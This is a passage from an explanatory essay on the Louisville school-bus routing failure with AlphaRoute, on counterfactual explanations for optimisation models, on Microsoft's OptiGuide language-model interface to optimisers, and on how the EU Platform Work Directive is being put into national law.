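Louisville's warnings came from people and were easy to understand, unlike the automatic e-mails about an obscure function that Knight Capital's staff had overlooked. In the auditors' survey months later, 77 per cent of principals recalled having more than a few concerns when they first saw their routes, and nearly all of those with concerns had told someone. One school's team pointed out that its buses would arrive more than an hour after dismissal. Central office staff essentially replied, "let's see what happens on the first day of school". A representative of the drivers' union also raised concerns. Several days before school opened, district leaders had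 a report listing more than 70 schools where they expected buses to be 20 to 30 minutes late.

The people best able to judge the routes saw them too late to change much. AlphaRoute dealt mainly with the head of the district's mapping department and a retired chief of staff. Months beforehand, the transportation director had asked to join the planning, but the district refused. His department's coordinators, who had always drawn up the routes, first saw the new ones in mid-July and found many problems. The final version arrived on about 17 July, just over three weeks before school started. AlphaRoute told the auditors it had meant that version to be only about 80 per cent complete.

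Even the officials who worked with AlphaRoute could do little to check its plans. In January the company had sent them proposed start times and charts of how many buses would be on the road. It told them that the solution involved longer walks and longer rides, but not how many students these would affect or how long each bus would take to complete all its runs. In July the district received the full data and access to AlphaRoute's software, but staff had only brief training in it and no other modern routing software. When they added a stop, they estimated the extra time with Google Maps or Waze.

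Under the three-question test, little of this looks like inherent opacity. Anyone with the data and the software could have changed 30 seconds to 60, kept the routes as they were, and listed the buses that would then run late. Nobody appears to have done so before 9 August. The district also kept some relevant facts from its elected school board. Staff expected to have about 550 drivers instead of the 650 they wanted, and AlphaRoute had estimated that the new choice of schools would require 125 more routes. The auditors found no sign that the board had seen either figure. This was secrecy, though the audit does not establish that anyone intended to mislead the board.

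### How the reviews divided the blame

The auditors blamed both the company and the district. Louisville Public Media (2024) summarised their findings as a shoddy plan, poor decisions and a problematic workplace culture. The auditors' presentation to Kentucky legislators that October, *Findings Regarding JCPS Transportation Efficiency and Effectiveness* (Prismatic Services, 2024), reported little evidence of active project management.

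AlphaRoute's chief executive, John Hanlon, disputed the timeline. He said the company had delivered a final product in May, and that in June the district had asked for an entirely new solution based on new data (Louisville Public Media, 2024). The audit also records a delivery in May but calls it an "initial solution". The auditors replied that the district would be unlikely to have cut transport to its magnet schools, which draw students from the whole county, if AlphaRoute's work had played no part. This argument is weak, because a district short of drivers might have made the same cut after a bad start with any plan.

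Louisville Public Media's *Pollio, top JCPS staff send board a formal response to transportation audit* (2024) reports that the district's leaders accepted nearly all of the recommendations but objected to how the lead auditor had presented them. The dispute leaves the sequence of events in June uncertain. It matters less for the timing assumptions, which the auditors found in a spreadsheet that both sides had used.

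### Asking what would have to change

The district had wanted later starts for teenagers, but Atherton High School started at 7:40 while three elementary schools nearby started at 9:40. The auditors could not tell whether AlphaRoute had tried to give high schools the later times first. Two of the elementary schools needed 23 morning buses between them, the same number as Atherton, so a swap looked possible, but it might not have worked because each bus also had to reach its other schools on time. AlphaRoute could have forced the swap in its software, solved the problem again and reported how many more buses the district would need.

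A counterfactual explanation describes what would have to be different for the other plan to be the best. *Counterfactual Explanations for Linear Optimization* (2024) looks for the smallest change in the model's data that would make a plan with the desired feature optimal. In the truck example, suppose the dispatcher wants to know what would send A to customer 1, and only the cost of B's trip to customer 2 can change. If that trip cost 3 instead of 4, both plans would cost 4 in total and the software could return either. Below 3, A would always go to customer 1. In the paper's terms, a cost of 3 gives a weak explanation, because at least one of the best plans has the desired feature, and a cost below 3 gives a strong one, because all of them do. A relative explanation requires only a plan with that feature whose cost stays within a chosen multiple of the original cost.

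The answer points the dispatcher to truck B, which she might not have thought to examine. If the cost of 4 reflects a bridge closure that has since ended, she has found an error in the data. But the explanation depends on which numbers are allowed to change. If only the cost of A's trip to customer 1 could change, it would have to fall from 1 to zero just to produce a tie. Someone who wanted to hide a doubtful assumption could keep it out of every explanation by leaving it off the list of changeable numbers.

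For a bus plan, the most useful numbers to vary are often in the constraints, such as the time allowed at each stop or the distance a child may walk. According to the 2024 paper, the usual approach becomes too slow for problems of realistic size once constraints can change. Another difficulty is that buses come in whole numbers. If a bus holds 66 students, a neighbourhood with 66 needs one bus and one with 67 needs two. A small change in the data may therefore have no effect or force the software to rearrange many routes.

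Researchers first studied problems with yes-or-no choices where only the costs could change. *Counterfactual Explanations for Integer Optimization Problems* (2025) extended this work to whole-number problems where both costs and constraints can vary. *Decision-Tree Surrogates for Weak Counterfactual Explanations in Integer Optimization* (October 2026) still identifies only a few methods for such problems and offers a faster, approximate one. An approximate method may miss the smallest change that would be enough. A planner using one might conclude that boarding would have to be 20 seconds faster at each stop to save a bus, when 12 seconds would do.

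### Asking the optimiser in plain language

Most planners cannot write constraints for an optimiser, so they have to ask a specialist to test an alternative. Microsoft tried to remove this step with OptiGuide, a system for planners who decide where to deploy servers for its Azure cloud service. *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Optimization* (2023) describes how a planner types a question and a language model turns it into a change to the optimiser's input. The optimiser then solves the changed problem, and the planner receives an answer based on the result.

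For the two trucks, the original problem could look like this, where each x is 1 if the truck makes that trip and 0 if it does not:

```
minimise  1*xA1 + 2*xA2 + 2*xB1 + 4*xB2
where     xA1 + xA2 = 1    (truck A makes one trip)
          xB1 + xB2 = 1    (truck B makes one trip)
          xA1 + xB1 = 1    (customer 1 gets one visit)
          xA2 + xB2 = 1    (customer 2 gets one visit)
```

If the dispatcher asks why A doesn't visit customer 1, the language model can add the line `xA1 = 1`. The optimiser then finds a total of 5, and the system can answer that the visit would raise the cost by 1. The optimiser supplies the figure, so the language model does not have to do the arithmetic or guess at a reason.

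The survey *Large Language Models in Operations Research* (2025) reports that OptiGuide was more than 90 per cent accurate in use at Azure. That accuracy is good enough for exploring options, but less reassuring for a planner who asks many questions. If each answer independently had a 90 per cent chance of being right, the chance of getting ten right answers in a row would be only about 35 per cent.

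A mistake in translating the question would be hard to notice. Suppose a planner asks what would happen if one retailer could not use factory F, and the language model adds a constraint that closes the factory to every retailer. The optimiser would give an exact answer to the wrong question. Showing planners the added constraint in ordinary words would help them catch the mistake, if they read it carefully.

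Some questions also have two reasonable meanings. "What happens if each stop takes 60 seconds?" could mean "Which buses will be late if the district keeps its routes?" or "How many more buses will the district need if it draws up new routes?" A system that always computes new routes answers the second question. In early August 2023, Louisville had already published its routes and urgently needed an answer to the first.

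Researchers have continued to develop the approach. *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions* (2025) gives examples of questions that such a system could answer, including whether a company could still meet all demand if it closed a factory and how it should reroute products after a change in tariffs. To prepare the language model, developers generate a large collection of questions paired with the code that answers them. Planners should presumably be most careful with questions unlike any in the collection.

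Unlike Louisville's bus coordinators, OptiGuide's users also have the advantage that their company controls both the optimiser and its data. A customer who buys a finished plan from a supplier can use a system like OptiGuide only if the supplier provides it.

### Who oversees logistics plans

Financial regulators supervise trading algorithms, and the European Commission can demand details of how a large platform ranks posts. In logistics, authorities may check drivers' hours and vehicle safety, but few examine the plans themselves, and they rarely ask why an optimiser chose a route. In Louisville, a 2020 state audit recommended including the transportation department in discussions about school choice. Nearly three years later, the district left that department out of its route planning, and nobody outside the district had the job of testing the plan before children used it.

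The European Union has approached the subject through workers' rights. Its Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, covers people who find work through digital labour platforms, such as food couriers and ride-hailing drivers. Mondaq's *EU Platform Work Directive* explains that a business counts as a platform if it provides a service at least partly by electronic means, does so at a customer's request, organises paid work by individuals as an essential part of the service, and uses automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions. This definition could include businesses that people don't usually call platforms. Whether it includes a parcel company that plans its drivers' routes with an optimiser may depend on how national laws apply these conditions.

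The directive gives workers the right to be informed about these automated systems, to have a human review significant decisions and to contest decisions that affect their working conditions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) adds that the directive bans "firing by algorithm" and requires platforms to explain how their systems monitor and evaluate workers. Platforms must also consult workers' representatives before introducing or substantially changing these systems.

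Human review is easiest for decisions about one person's record. If a platform suspends a courier for late deliveries, a reviewer can look up the deliveries and find that a restaurant caused the delays. Review is harder when a courier asks why an order went to someone else. In the truck example, A's driver lost the nearest customer because of B's costs, and on a real platform the reason may depend on where dozens of other couriers were at that moment. A useful answer would be that giving this courier the order would have delayed two other deliveries by a total of 12 minutes. A reviewer would need the saved data and a way to rerun the assignment to check that answer, and the authority to change the result. A single lost order may also be too minor to qualify for review.

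These rights benefit the worker. Customers, or parents waiting at a bus stop, get no explanation of a plan under the directive.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Of the 27, only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time, according to an EUobserver analysis reported in 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). About ten others had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had met some of the requirements. In late November, eight states, including Germany, had not published a draft law, according to Human Rights Watch.

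In some countries the new laws could leave workers worse off. Silvia Rainone, a researcher at the European Trade Union Institute, sees a serious risk that the Czech government will use the directive to weaken labour protections in other sectors, according to Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026). The European Commission can take states that are late in adopting a directive to court, where they can face large fines. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice fined Germany 34 million euros for its delay in adopting an earlier directive on whistleblowers.
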